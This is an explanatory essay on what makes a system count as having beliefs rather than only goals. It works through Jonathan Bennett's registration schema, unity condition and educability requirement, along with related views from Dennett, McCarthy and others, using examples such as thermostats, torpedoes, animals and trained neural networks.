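# What makes a system count as having beliefs and not only goals

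## What is the difference between pursuing a goal and having a belief?

Many things pursue goals, in the sense that they tend to bring about some result despite changes in their surroundings. A homing torpedo closes on a ship that is trying to get away, and a rat in a maze reaches the food by whichever route is open. People pursue goals too, but they also have beliefs, meaning that they take the world to be a certain way and act accordingly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the rat, the torpedo, or a neural network that has learned to play a game has beliefs as well. The dispute is about what a system needs, beyond a goal, for any of its states to count as a belief.

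In the spring of 1963, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett was trying to understand an argument of Kant's when he caught himself equating the ability to judge that something is so with the ability to say that it is so (*Preface of second edition of Rationality*, 1986). He did not think the two were the same, but when he tried to work out what he did think, he got stuck on a simple case. An amoeba in a saucer oozes north, away from a drop of acid. Bennett could not explain why the amoeba was not thereby saying, or at least showing that it thought, that there was acid to the south. He spent about twelve hours a day that summer writing to find an answer, and the result was his book *Rationality* (1964).

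The amoeba's lack of language does not show that it has no beliefs, and neither does the fact that its movement is only chemistry. Bennett came to hold that beliefs about the past and about what is generally true need language, but he denied that belief as such needs it. Descartes denied that any animals have thoughts because he believed physical causes could account for everything they do. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, replied that this reasoning makes the existence of human thought depend on there being human behaviour that physics cannot explain, which would be rash to bet on. If a complete physical explanation of behaviour does not rule out people having beliefs, it does not rule out the amoeba having them either.

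### Goals without beliefs

The amoeba has a goal in at least one clear sense. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave an account of purpose meant to cover both machines and organisms. Their essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

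"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes an object from outside. The input is any external event that modifies the object, and the output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose.

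The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the target carry information about the gap between the torpedo and the target, and the steering responds to shrink that gap. If the ship turns, the gap changes and the steering changes with it. A snake striking at a frog is different, because the strike is too quick for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished predictive from non-predictive feedback. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source.

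So the amoeba is a modest example of a goal-directed system, one that tends to do whatever will bring about a certain result across varied circumstances.

The 1943 account deliberately leaves out the inner organisation of the object, since its method looks only at how input relates to output. (It lets some of this back in by noting that a machine for trailing a moving light needs a structure adequate for interpreting the light as well as a photoelectric cell.) For the question about belief, a more serious omission is that the account has no place for a mistake. Suppose that the ship drops a noisemaker and the torpedo veers off after it. In the language of feedback, "error" is the distance between the torpedo and its goal, so the error is shrinking if the goal is the source of the noise and growing if the goal is the ship. If a human pilot made the same turn, we would say that he thought the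 decoy was the ship, and neither description captures that.

Defining a goal also requires some reference to information. No animal does *whatever* will bring it food. Bennett (1983) wrote in *Cognitive ethology* that, for any animal, he could rig a situation in which it would get food if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal would not do this unless it somehow had the information that doing so would bring food. A usable definition therefore has to describe a system that does whatever, according to its information, will bring about the result. Bennett coined the deliberately neutral word "registration" for a system's taking in that something is so, whether or not this amounts to belief.

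In his 1990 paper, Bennett put the core idea more loosely, saying that an animal with a certain goal is in a condition such that it does whatever it *thinks* will achieve that goal. If this defined every kind of goal, then by definition nothing could have a goal without having beliefs, and we would have to grant the amoeba both or neither. If we replace "thinks" with "registers", we can grant that the amoeba has a goal and some sensitivity to where the acid is, and still ask whether it believes anything.

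### Belief, desire and content

A belief is a state in which a system takes something to be true. That something is the belief's content, which English usually expresses with a "that" clause. The amoeba, if it believes anything, believes that there is acid to the south. A desire is a state that moves a system towards making something true. It also has content, which can be the same as a belief's, as when one sailor believes that the wind will drop and another wants it to.

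The two sailors differ in how their states are supposed to match the world. A belief is meant to fit the way things are, and if it does not, the belief is wrong and ought to change. If a sailor wants the wind to drop and it keeps blowing, the desire is not incorrect, and satisfying it requires the wind to change. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A weather forecast and a restaurant order differ in a similar way. A forecast of rain is wrong if the sun shines, but an order for soup is not wrong if bread arrives, and the kitchen has to correct the mistake.

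It follows that beliefs can be false. It also seems to follow that they should respond to evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports that several philosophers who disagree about much else, including Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and John Searle, accept that beliefs are by nature revisable in light of sensory evidence. None of the three thinks that a creature must understand what a belief is to revise one.

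A system with beliefs can miss its goal because one of them is false, even if it carries out its actions well. Bennett distinguished failures of execution, such as a slip of the paw, from failures caused by cognitive error. A cat fails in the second way when it waits all afternoon at a hole that the mouse has left by another exit. Its behaviour would suit a situation in which the mouse was still in the hole, and describing the error requires mentioning that non-actual situation. We can do so with a "that" clause, as in "the cat believes that the mouse is in the hole".

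An animal does what it thinks will bring about what it wants, so explaining its behaviour requires both a belief and a desire. If a dog believes there is a stranger at the door, we cannot predict what it will do unless we also know whether it wants company, food or to be left in peace. If we know only that it wants food, we cannot predict where it will go without knowing where it thinks the food is. For the same reason, we can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour only by assuming something about its desires, and vice versa.

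Any behaviour fits endlessly many pairs of belief and desire. Bennett's example is an animal that climbs a tree. It may have wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or wanted a mate and thought one was waiting there. If observers can adjust either the belief or the desire to suit the other, they can explain whatever the animal does but can't predict it.

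Bennett's solution was to constrain beliefs and desires separately. An animal's beliefs must relate in some regular way to what is present to its senses, so an observer needs a general theory of what the animal is apt to believe in a given kind of surroundings. Its desires must stay fairly steady or change for visible reasons, as when a hungry animal has eaten its fill. An observer who respects both constraints and still accounts for the behaviour correctly has learned something about the animal, and can use it to predict what the animal will do next. Bennett agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that two somewhat different accounts of an animal's mind might sometimes fit equally well, with no fact to decide between them, but he did not think this indeterminacy was great enough to undermine attributing beliefs and desires to animals.

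A case from child psychology illustrates what belief adds to a goal. The psychologist Henry Wellman reported that very young children interpret other people's behaviour with something like the concept of desire but without the concept of belief. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, preferred to say that a five-year-old predicts what someone will do from what that person wants and believes, while a two-year-old uses what the person wants and what the child *itself* believes. The two methods give the same prediction unless the other person is wrong or uninformed. Someone who describes a torpedo purely in terms of its goal does much the same as the two-year-old, using their own knowledge of where the ship is and attributing no belief about it to the torpedo.

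### Whether, which, and how anyone could tell

People who argue about the beliefs of animals or machines are often arguing about different things. One question is whether a system has beliefs at all. When a lizard shoots out its tongue at a fly, it may want the fly and think that this is the way to catch it. Or a particular visual stimulus may simply trigger a particular tongue movement, in which case we don't need beliefs of any kind to explain what the lizard does.

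A separate dispute is over which beliefs a system has. When a dog digs in the garden, it may think that there is a bone there, or it may think that it buried a bone there earlier and that buried bones stay put. Both descriptions credit the dog with beliefs, but with different content. The philosopher David Armstrong, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that when people say a dog believes the cat is up the tree, they ordinarily mean to pick out the state of affairs the belief is about, and leave open how the dog thinks of cats and trees. Someone can therefore be confident that an animal has beliefs while being unsure how to word them.

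Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, held that we attribute mental states to others on the evidence of their behaviour, and that no other basis looks even remotely plausible. Facts about a brain might help in a particular case, but only because somebody had already linked both that kind of brain state and that kind of mental state to a kind of behaviour. This is a claim about how an observer finds out about mental states. Bennett refused to reduce belief itself to behaviour, because beliefs are supposed to help explain what an animal does, which they could not do if they were just facts about what it does.

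Some philosophers would not separate these questions. On Dennett's view, as the encyclopedia presents it, having beliefs just *is* behaving in ways that are well predicted and explained by assuming one has them, so good evidence of belief leaves nothing further to discover. Critics object that this attributes beliefs to too many things, even thermostats and laptops. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, called the issue moot. He argued that more facts about animals' psychology would not end the disagreement, because it is about whether the concept of belief properly applies to them. Stich is right that some of the dispute is about the concept, but a concept can be made more definite, and a proposal about what belief requires is an attempt to do that.

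Having beliefs also differs from being conscious, since a state might be true or false and guide action without feeling like anything. Searle disagrees and counts beliefs as conscious states.

### Trained systems

Some of the systems in dispute are artificial neural networks or are built on them. A *neural network* is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and its *weights* are the numbers that determine the calculations. *Training* sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its output is from a target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In *reinforcement learning*, the network has no target output to match. Instead, the result of each action receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that earned a high reward more likely. A *language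 model* is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before, usually with further training, some of it by reinforcement learning. Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, and it receives new information through its *context*, the text or other input available to it during one run. An *agent* built on a language model adds a program that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as a web search, and puts the results into the context before the model takes its next step. Experience can therefore affect such a system through its weights during training and through its context during a run.

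### Bennett's proposal

In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), Bennett proposed that what a goal-directed system registers amounts to belief only if the system is educable and inquisitive. An educable system can change what it registers, or how it comes to register it, in light of experience. An inquisitive system tends to act to get information it lacks. These requirements are not strict, because Bennett took the difference between mere registration and belief to be a matter of degree.

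## When does goal-seeking behaviour justify talk of thoughts at all?

Educability and inquisitiveness are conditions for belief in a system that already registers facts about its surroundings, but many things reach an end by varied routes without registering anything. A river gets to the sea around whatever hills are in its way, and nobody would explain its course by saying that it registers where the valleys are. Bennett therefore had to explain how a hunting animal differs from a river before he could say what belief adds. In doing so, he often used "thinks" and "wants" loosely, to cover registering and having a goal as well as belief and desire proper.

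### How registration gets its meaning

If a squirrel under a tree full of nuts climbs, it will soon be eating. Bennett, building on an idea of the philosopher Charles Taylor, would describe this squirrel as "climbing/eating". In general, an animal is A/G when it can do A and doing A would soon bring it the result G.

A squirrel will not climb for nuts that it has had no chance to detect, so the schema on which the rest of the account depends refers to what the animal registers:

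*Whenever x registers that doing A will bring about G, x does A, provided that x is physically able to.*

Bennett defined registration by its place in the schema, not separately in terms of brain states or experiences. The squirrel registers that climbing will bring food if what it senses has put it in a state that makes it climb when its goal is food. The same state would not make it climb if it were looking for a mate. A goal is whatever makes such states lead to these movements and not others. Because each notion depends on the other, a single movement can't reveal both, so Bennett wanted an animal's beliefs to vary regularly with its surroundings and its desires to stay fairly steady.

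The schema also treats information about means to ends as basic. Suppose a monkey gives a warning cry because it thinks there is a predator nearby. That thought alone does not lead to any particular movement. According to Bennett, we can attribute it only as an explanation of why the monkey thinks that crying out will keep its companions safe.

As it stands, though, the schema is too easy to satisfy. Even a thermostat satisfies it, since it closes its switch whenever it "registers" that doing so will warm the room.

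### Why physiology does not replace talk of thoughts

Why explain an animal's movements by thoughts and wants if physics and chemistry can explain them too? Bennett's answer, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), was that explanations by thoughts and wants bring out patterns that the physical explanations miss. He was willing to assume that every movement an animal makes has a complete physical explanation, and the concepts of physics and chemistry apply far more widely than "wants food" and allow more precision. He also considered three other answers. The first is Descartes's, that physical causes cannot account for some human movements, which Bennett thought nobody believed any longer. The second is that we often don't know the physical explanation and have to make do. The third is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at things however we choose.

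Bennett had illustrated this earlier with two observers who predict what an animal will do when a predator threatens it. The first is a physiologist who knows the state of the animal's brain in superhuman detail. The second knows only what the animal thinks and wants. If the physiologist's knowledge is perfect, he can predict every limb movement as the animal climbs a tree. If it is slightly less than perfect, he can predict that the animal will head for the tree and make climbing-like movements, but for all he knows it will stop just short of the trunk or fail to hold on. He therefore can't predict that it will do something likely to save its life. The second observer can predict this, though perhaps without knowing whether the animal will climb, swim or lie still.

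Neither way of grouping the possible movements is more correct than the other. Someone who wants to know whether animals escape, eat or mate has a good reason to group the movements as the second observer does. But this defence of talk about thoughts works only if there is a pattern for the physiologist to miss.

### The unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, turned the defence into a requirement, which he called the unity condition. A system genuinely has thoughts and wants only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two demands:

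- A single account in terms of thoughts and one kind of goal, G, covers the whole class: each time, the system acted as it did because it thought that this was how to get G.
- No one mechanistic generalisation covers that class.

A mechanistic generalisation, in this sense, links inputs of one sensory kind with outputs of one motor kind. The intrinsic nature of an input determines its sensory kind, such as a particular smell or a dark patch of a certain size in the visual field. A motor kind likewise depends on the movement itself, for instance on which muscles contract and how.

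An account in terms of thoughts groups the same events differently. The inputs belong together because each is evidence that something the animal can do will bring it its goal G, which makes them what Bennett called an *evidential* kind. A whiff of fox, a snapping twig and a reddish shape in the grass have no smell, sound or colour in common, but a rabbit may take each as evidence of a fox. The outputs belong together because each is likely to bring about G, which makes them an *instrumental* kind. Bolting and freezing use the rabbit's muscles very differently, but both may save it.

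Inputs belong to one sensory kind if they differ only in a few parameters, such as distance and direction. This depends on how the animal senses them, not on how they appear to us. For example, several scenes might seem to us to share only evidence that some other animal is frightened. If the animal we are studying is responding each time to one characteristic smell, the inputs belong to a single sensory kind.

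Bennett held that when a sensory-motor generalisation and an evidential-instrumental one cover the same events, we should prefer the sensory-motor one, because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely. He allowed that even two or three mechanistic generalisations might together take precedence over an account in terms of thoughts. If that account covers the work of thousands of mechanisms, we are fully entitled to it. For numbers in between, he called it "permissible but not very good".

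### A thermostat, a vending machine, a chameleon and a hunter

A thermostat set to 68 degrees closes its switch whenever its own temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens it whenever its temperature rises to 70. We might say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, but Bennett pointed out that the description of the switch covers all the same behaviour without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. He concluded that the account in terms of thoughts and wants is false of the thermostat, but still worth considering because it shows the structure of such accounts in a simple case.

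Unlike the thermostat, which fits the schema but fails the unity condition, an ordinary vending machine does not fit the schema at all. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that dispenses a Coke for a dime when it is in one state and for a nickel when it is in another. Putting in a nickel moves it from the first state to the second. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. But the machine never does anything to get a nickel, so there is no action A that it does whenever it "thinks" A will bring one.

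It is more plausible to credit a chameleon with thoughts when it flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. But suppose we discover that one fairly simple mechanism causally links the fly's distance to when the tongue moves, and the fly's position to where the tongue goes. Differences in the fly's position would then be only different inputs to the same mechanism. Bennett expected thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" and took this response as evidence that our ordinary idea of thinking includes something like the unity condition. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because some people react the same way on hearing that any mechanism at all is responsible, and that reaction would count against human thought too.

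Suppose an animal gets food by running, climbing, digging, swimming, leaping, or keeping still and quiet. Various sights, smells and sounds prompt it to act, but no single stimulus or movement occurs every time. The episodes are alike in that the animal has evidence that something it can do will bring it food, and it does that thing. An observer who has noticed this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if she can't predict how.

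An observer may be wrong that there is no common stimulus, and Bennett described how she could check. Suppose an animal cries out whenever a black patch appears near the middle of a clear sky and takes up at least 1 per cent of its visual field. It may simply be wired to do so, or it may have the safety of its group as a goal and think that it sees a predator. The observer varies the circumstances and eventually finds dozens of kinds of stimulus that produce the cry. She might still discover a faint smell or high-pitched sound that was present every time, which would restore the simple explanation. She might also find nothing that unites the cases. But if the only thing they have in common is that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, she needs the words "there is a predator nearby" to say what unites them. In Bennett's view, this entitles her to say the animal thinks that there is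 a predator nearby.

The same procedure helps to decide which thoughts to attribute. A monkey's alarm call might be meant to make the others climb trees or to make them think that a leopard is near. If the others always end up in a tree when they hear it, we should keep the simpler description, that the caller wants them in the trees. To say that it wants to give them a belief, we would need evidence that they use the information in many different ways and that the monkey calls whenever any of those uses is possible. Bennett doubted that any non-human animal would ever meet this standard, but he did not consider that a fault in the standard.

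### In defence of the thermostat's beliefs

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought thermostats have a few beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. In his simplest account, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and its goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat and that he was partly trying to provoke people who considered them sloppy.

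For McCarthy, a good ascription of beliefs to a machine should include their obvious consequences, change sensibly as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. It should make the machine's behaviour look somewhat rational, and it should contain no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, which means ascribing none to stones. A note in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* adds that complexity is not the main thing, since cars are more complex than thermostats and yet it is hard to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to them. Bennett could agree about complexity, because a machine can have any number of parts without fitting the schema.

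Such ascriptions can be a quick way to list the possible faults in a system, as in McCarthy's example from his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake. The downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the flow of water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

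This kind of usefulness isn't enough for thermostats to meet Bennett's standard. McCarthy said that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program were about the limits of our knowledge. For instance, we usually cannot observe the program's current state or simulate it fast enough. That is close to the view that we talk of thoughts because nothing better is available to us, and Bennett thought it would be regrettable if belief and desire had no better justification.

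A better argument in McCarthy is that beliefs vary less across all possible thermostats than the devices for measuring temperature do. One thermostat might use a strip of metal and another an electronic sensor, and "it believes the room is too cold" would describe both. They really do have this in common, and a description of either mechanism would miss it. But Bennett's condition is about the inputs and outputs of one system. Each thermostat contains a single mechanism, which accounts for everything it does. Attributing beliefs to thermostats groups one with another, but it does not connect episodes in any one thermostat's history that would otherwise have nothing in common.

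Daniel Dennett gave the more general version of the permissive view. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Treating something this way is called taking the *intentional stance* towards it. Dennett was willing to take this stance even towards a thermostat, which on this view turns on the heating because it perceives that the room is too cold, wants it warmer and thinks that closing its switch will help.

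Bennett was sympathetic to Dennett's view but wanted it to be stricter. He agreed that the thermostat and the thinking animal have something in common. However, Dennett often sounded as though anyone may take the intentional stance towards anything. Bennett suggested that this might seem wrong to people because they are sure that thermostats have no hidden pattern for the stance to reveal. He noticed that Dennett often relied on the unity condition without stating it. For example, Dennett had written that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation of some behaviour counts against explaining it in terms of beliefs. Dennett also accepted that there is a fact about whether a thing's behaviour shows patterns of the right kind. Bennett advised him to state the condition explicitly and drop the word "stance", which made him sound less of a realist than he was. The condition does not put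 artefacts at a disadvantage, because it concerns only the degree and kind of complexity in a thing's behaviour.

Dennett had already declined an invitation to be more systematic in a 1983 reply to Bennett, which he later reprinted in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*. He said that the two of them were mostly reaching the same conclusions by the same means, and that a proper theory here was a "philosophical fantasy". Good car mechanics have a great deal of systematic knowledge about cars without formal definitions of the main concepts of their trade. This is a fair point about most cases, but it is less convincing for thermostats, where the two philosophers described the facts in the same way and still disagreed about what those facts justify saying.

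Dennett later raised a further difficulty about stotting, the high leaps that some gazelles make while a predator is chasing them. The leaps show that the gazelle is fit and not worth pursuing, and a weak gazelle cannot fake them. Dennett suspected that Bennett's reasoning would forbid us to explain stotting in this way if a simple trigger controls it. But he also said that neither the gazelle nor the lion has to understand why stotting works. There can be a reason for the leaps that the gazelle itself does not have. Bennett's condition restricts what we may say about the gazelle's own thoughts, so someone who accepts it can still explain why natural selection favoured the leaps.

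### Objections to the unity condition

Bennett reported that the philosopher Donald Davidson had understood him to imply that a scientist could take away an animal's thoughts by discovering how it works. (Davidson's own argument against animal belief, that a believer needs the concept of belief, is separate.) Bennett answered that whether thoughts guide a behaviour depends on whether a single mechanism explains all of it, not on whether anybody knows about that mechanism. A biologist who finds such a mechanism has therefore learned that thoughts never guided the behaviour.

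The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition wrongly excludes a creature with only one way of catching flies. It seems odd that having a single technique should disqualify it from wanting flies and thinking that it can get them. Bennett distinguished two such creatures. If one kind of stimulus always triggers the movement, he saw no strong reason to say that thoughts are involved, and he would have thought worse of his theory if it implied that they were. If many different clues lead the creature to make the same movement, it does seem to be thinking, but it also meets the condition, because its inputs are not all of one sensory kind.

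Peacocke's criticism led Bennett to modify slightly his position in *Linguistic Behaviour*. He now said explicitly that varied input is enough to justify talk of thoughts. An animal that gives the same warning cry in response to many different signs of danger may well think that there is a predator nearby. The reverse, varied behaviour in response to uniform input, could not happen. One uniform smell would have to make an animal run on some days, climb on others and dig on others, with no other difference in what it sensed, and the movement would usually have to get it food. Bennett called this magic, because nothing would explain how the animal chose the right movement.

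Bennett thought that we could easily be entitled to confidence that no single mechanism controls an animal's behaviour, even if we know little about nervous systems. Running, digging, swimming and keeping quiet involve different muscles and different uses of the same muscles, and the sights, smells and sounds that lead to them are just as diverse. This makes a single mechanism very improbable, although it doesn't rule out a common trigger, such as a smell, that observers haven't noticed.

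On Bennett's way of counting mechanisms, one brain can contain thousands of them or only one. Descartes had argued that a machine would need a particular arrangement of its organs for each particular action, and so could not have enough arrangements to act sensibly in all the circumstances of life, as people can through reason. Bennett accepted that a purely physical creature needs a distinct mechanism for each distinct rule of the form "in circumstances E, do A", apart from rules that differ only in their parameters. A thinking creature must therefore contain an enormous number of mechanisms. He saw nothing impossible in this, partly because two mechanisms can share most of their matter.

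### How to attribute error

An account of thought has to allow for mistakes. Bennett observed that if a system could never be wrong or ignorant, "it believes that there is food here" would mean no more than "there is food here". Yet the hunting animal above seems always to be right, since on every occasion there is something it can do to get food.

Bennett corrected this with what he called the comparison set. For a cat waiting at a mouse hole, the set contains all the situations that are relevantly similar, given what the cat can perceive, and in which it can actually do something to get food. On this account, the cat acts in a way that would probably get it food *if* its situation belonged to that set, as it usually does. When the mouse has left by another exit, the hole still looks and smells to the cat like holes with mice in them, so the cat mistakenly behaves as it would at one of those.

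It is not always obvious which similarities are relevant. Dennett's challenge was to explain how we could decide that an animal had made a mistake without appealing to what evolution designed it to do. Bennett considered an animal that catches and eats flies, but sometimes snaps up a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. Suppose its behaviour is complex enough to justify talk of thoughts. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong. We could also say that it thinks "fly" when it gets a fly and "bark" when it gets bark, that it always thinks it is getting one or the other, or that it always thinks it is getting something small and dark. Only the first of these accounts allows the animal to be mistaken.

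If natural selection had favoured the animal's snapping because it brought in flies, Dennett would say that the animal thought it was getting a fly when it snapped at the bark. Bennett agreed that this history would help but did not think it necessary, since we can also look at the animal's other behaviour. If it goes after flies in various other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that its fairly permanent goal is flies and not bark. It is then reasonable to say that it thought the bark was a fly.

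If the animal has no other dealings with either, we might conclude that its snapping doesn't involve thoughts. If the rest of its behaviour is rich enough that we want to count the snapping as involving thoughts too, we could use facts about health or evolution to decide what it thinks it is getting, or just say that it correctly thinks it is getting something small and dark. Bennett didn't mind which we choose, because we can still attribute errors to the animal in the rest of its behaviour.

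Dennett had used another vending machine to approach the problem. It accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas, and after years in the United States it is moved to a bar in Panama. Dennett thought its owners' wishes settled which coins it then accepts by mistake. Bennett replied that we don't have to find any errors in a machine this simple, and that our failure to find them is no reason against attributing errors to animals. A torpedo that veers after a noisemaker seems to be in the same position if one kind of sound always steers it in one way. Nothing else it does with ships or noisemakers would show which of them it was after. Its makers wanted it to hit a ship, but that is a fact about the makers and doesn't settle what the torpedo was after.

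### Why unity may not be enough for belief

Bennett proposed the unity condition as necessary for thought but denied that it was sufficient. A system might satisfy it by coincidence. He imagined a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a separate reason. They happen to be all and only the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. "Joe hates cities with wards" unites all forty cases, but it does not explain any of them or give us a reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he visits. Likewise, an animal might contain many mechanisms that happen to get it food. Saying that it wants food would then summarize what we had seen without explaining it, and Bennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it explains. He later argued that either learning or evolution has to supply what is missing.

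In *Linguistic Behaviour*, Bennett described a lake whose behaviour tends to preserve the local wildlife. He said that the lake does not have this goal because a simple mechanistic pattern covers the same behaviour, and he implied that this was the only reason. Readers objected, and he came to agree that there were other reasons too.

How a system gets from input to output internally might also matter. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man produces sensible Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols that he does not understand. Bennett thought this showed that our concepts of belief and desire probably do place some constraint on what goes on inside a system, but showed almost nothing about what that constraint is. He tentatively suggested that mechanisms serving the same goal should be more likely to overlap physically than mechanisms serving different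 goals.

The account so far also leaves out memory. Much of what an animal senses has no immediate effect on what it does but changes how it responds later, as when it sees where a stream is and drinks there the next day. Bennett called this cognitive dynamics and thought that a system without it might not count as thinking. Block's vending machine has a little of it, since a nickel can change how the machine responds to the next nickel without changing anything outwardly. Describing such effects purely as links between inputs and outputs would take an astronomical number of very complicated links, and Bennett saw this as the reason to suppose that there are cognitive states in between.

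A system might have information and goals without having beliefs and desires. In *Linguistic Behaviour*, Bennett held that some systems genuinely pursue goals in light of what they register, but that "believes" and "wants" are too strong for them. He thought they lacked educability, among other things, though he said in 1983 that he had probably drawn the boundary in slightly the wrong place.

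## Why might belief require the ability to learn?

In section 25 of *Linguistic Behaviour*, Bennett used educability as part of the distinction between registering and believing. According to Ackerman's critical notice of the book (1978), Bennett included it because it helps to ground the notion of belief in behaviour. In 1983 Bennett wrote that belief is a kind of registration and that what sets it apart is a matter of degree. In 1991 he wrote that he had offered educability as "part of what makes the difference" between registering and believing.

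These accounts do not define belief, since they do not claim that anything which registers facts, learns and seeks information has beliefs. They also do not claim that a system must be able to learn in order to believe anything. If educability is only part of the difference, and the difference is a matter of degree, then a system that learns more is closer to having beliefs than an otherwise similar system that learns less. The same must be true of inquisitiveness, which the 1991 paper does not mention, if the difference as a whole is one of degree. Bennett expected the concept of belief to apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and so on down to animals that have only something weaker. He thought it was far more important to understand the structure belief shares with simpler kinds of registration than to say where belief begins.

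Bennett described educability most clearly by imagining an animal without it. The animal picks up all kinds of information about how to get food and acts on it. But if one of its responses starts to bring it something unpleasant instead of food, it never drops that response, and if it discovers by chance that something else works, it never adds that to its repertoire. Bennett called such animals "behaviorally frozen". They would seem intelligent until a relevant change in their surroundings left them in difficulties they could not escape, and a modest number of such changes would kill them. Bennett was willing to bet that no such animals exist, because behaviour that complex is very unlikely to evolve unless individuals can also adapt to changes they discover. He saw nothing incoherent in the idea, though, so we can still ask whether a frozen animal would have beliefs.

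### Three ways for a state to change

Even an animal that cannot learn does not always react the same way to the same thing. Its responses switch on and off with its alertness, its blood sugar and how recently it has mated. These changes are not learning, because they don't depend on evidence about the world. Other changes do depend on what the animal senses, and they are easy to confuse with one another. Bennett's fly-catcher, which sometimes snaps up bits of bark, can illustrate three of them.

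When a bit of bark drifts into view, the animal enters the state that makes it snap. If the wind carries the bark away before the animal snaps, the state ends. This is *tracking*, in which the state follows the input, as a thermostat's temperature follows the room's.

Now suppose the bark stays in view and the animal begins to stalk it, but gives up when it smells wood or sees the bark crumble against a stone. The animal had registered that snapping at this object would bring food. It no longer registers this, although the dark speck is still there. This is the *withdrawal* of a particular registration in response to contrary evidence.

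Finally, suppose that after snapping up bark a dozen times, the animal stops snapping at small dark things that drift with the wind and snaps only at those that fly across the wind. The animal has changed which sights make it register that snapping will bring food. We can call this *learning which clues to trust*. Learning a new way to catch flies also counts, because on Bennett's account the basic registrations are about means to ends. An animal that learns to dig for grubs has come to register, on certain clues, that digging will bring food.

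Tracking can't be enough for belief, or the thermostat would have beliefs. Tracking also doesn't require the ability to correct errors. The animal's state is wrong as soon as the bark appears, but it ends only because the bark disappears, not because the animal corrects its mistake.

Withdrawal is closer to what Carruthers, Tye and Searle mean when they say that beliefs are by nature revisable in light of sensory evidence. But a frozen animal could also withdraw a response if evolution had built in a rule that a smell of wood stops it from snapping. With only that rule, "a dark speck and no smell of wood" is just a slightly more complicated trigger. Withdrawal looks more like a change of mind if many different things can cause it and all they have in common is that each is evidence that the speck is not a fly. In effect, this applies the unity condition to what stops a response as well as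 to what starts it.

A frozen animal cannot learn which clues to trust at all. It may find out about one bit of bark and then the next, but it never learns anything about windblown specks in general. This is a serious limitation, but it may not show that the animal never really takes itself to have been wrong, since no creature can revise everything. Something has to determine how a mouthful of bark affects what the animal does next time, and if the animal can revise that as well, something else has to determine how. The most plausible view is that a creature must be able to withdraw any particular belief, while learning which clues to trust is an ability of the whole creature, which it can have to a greater or lesser degree. This fits Bennett's claim that educability is only part of the difference.

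Learning a response is not by itself a sign of belief. Bennett thought that if a simple link between stimulus and movement explains everything an animal does about leopards, it is irrelevant whether the link is innate or learned, because either way we have no reason to mention thoughts about leopards. An observer can vary the circumstances to test whether the animal's behavior involves more than such a link. Bennett allowed her to count what the animal does after several trials as well as on the first, since it may need the trials to learn what is evidence of leopards and how to escape them.

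Dennett, by contrast, wrote that intelligence is revealed by novel acts, ones that prior training or habit could not plausibly explain. Bennett agreed that such acts are impressive, but for a different reason. If a clever act owed nothing to the animal's past, he argued, it would have to be a built-in reaction occurring for the first time, and so would not be evidence of much intellect. He thought it better to say that the animal extends what it has already learned to a problem very different from those it has met before, perhaps by trying out solutions in its imagination.

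### Why explanations by goals need learning or evolution

In 1991 Bennett found another role for learning while addressing a worry that *Linguistic Behaviour* had overlooked. An animal's food-getting mechanisms, like Joe's forty hatreds, might go together only by coincidence. As Bennett summarised the argument in 1993, whatever explains must also be able to predict. If talk of beliefs and desires is to explain behaviour, the generalisation "this animal does what it thinks will get it food" must therefore hold for cases we have not yet observed.

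If an animal has often responded to a certain smell by running, we can easily predict that it will do so again. That prediction relies on a single mechanism and does not involve thoughts or wants. It is harder to predict what an animal will do through one mechanism from what it has done through others. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim, climb and kill to get food, each time in response to different evidence. Now it has a new kind of evidence, and it would have to dig to get the food. Why should its running and swimming give us any reason to expect it to dig?

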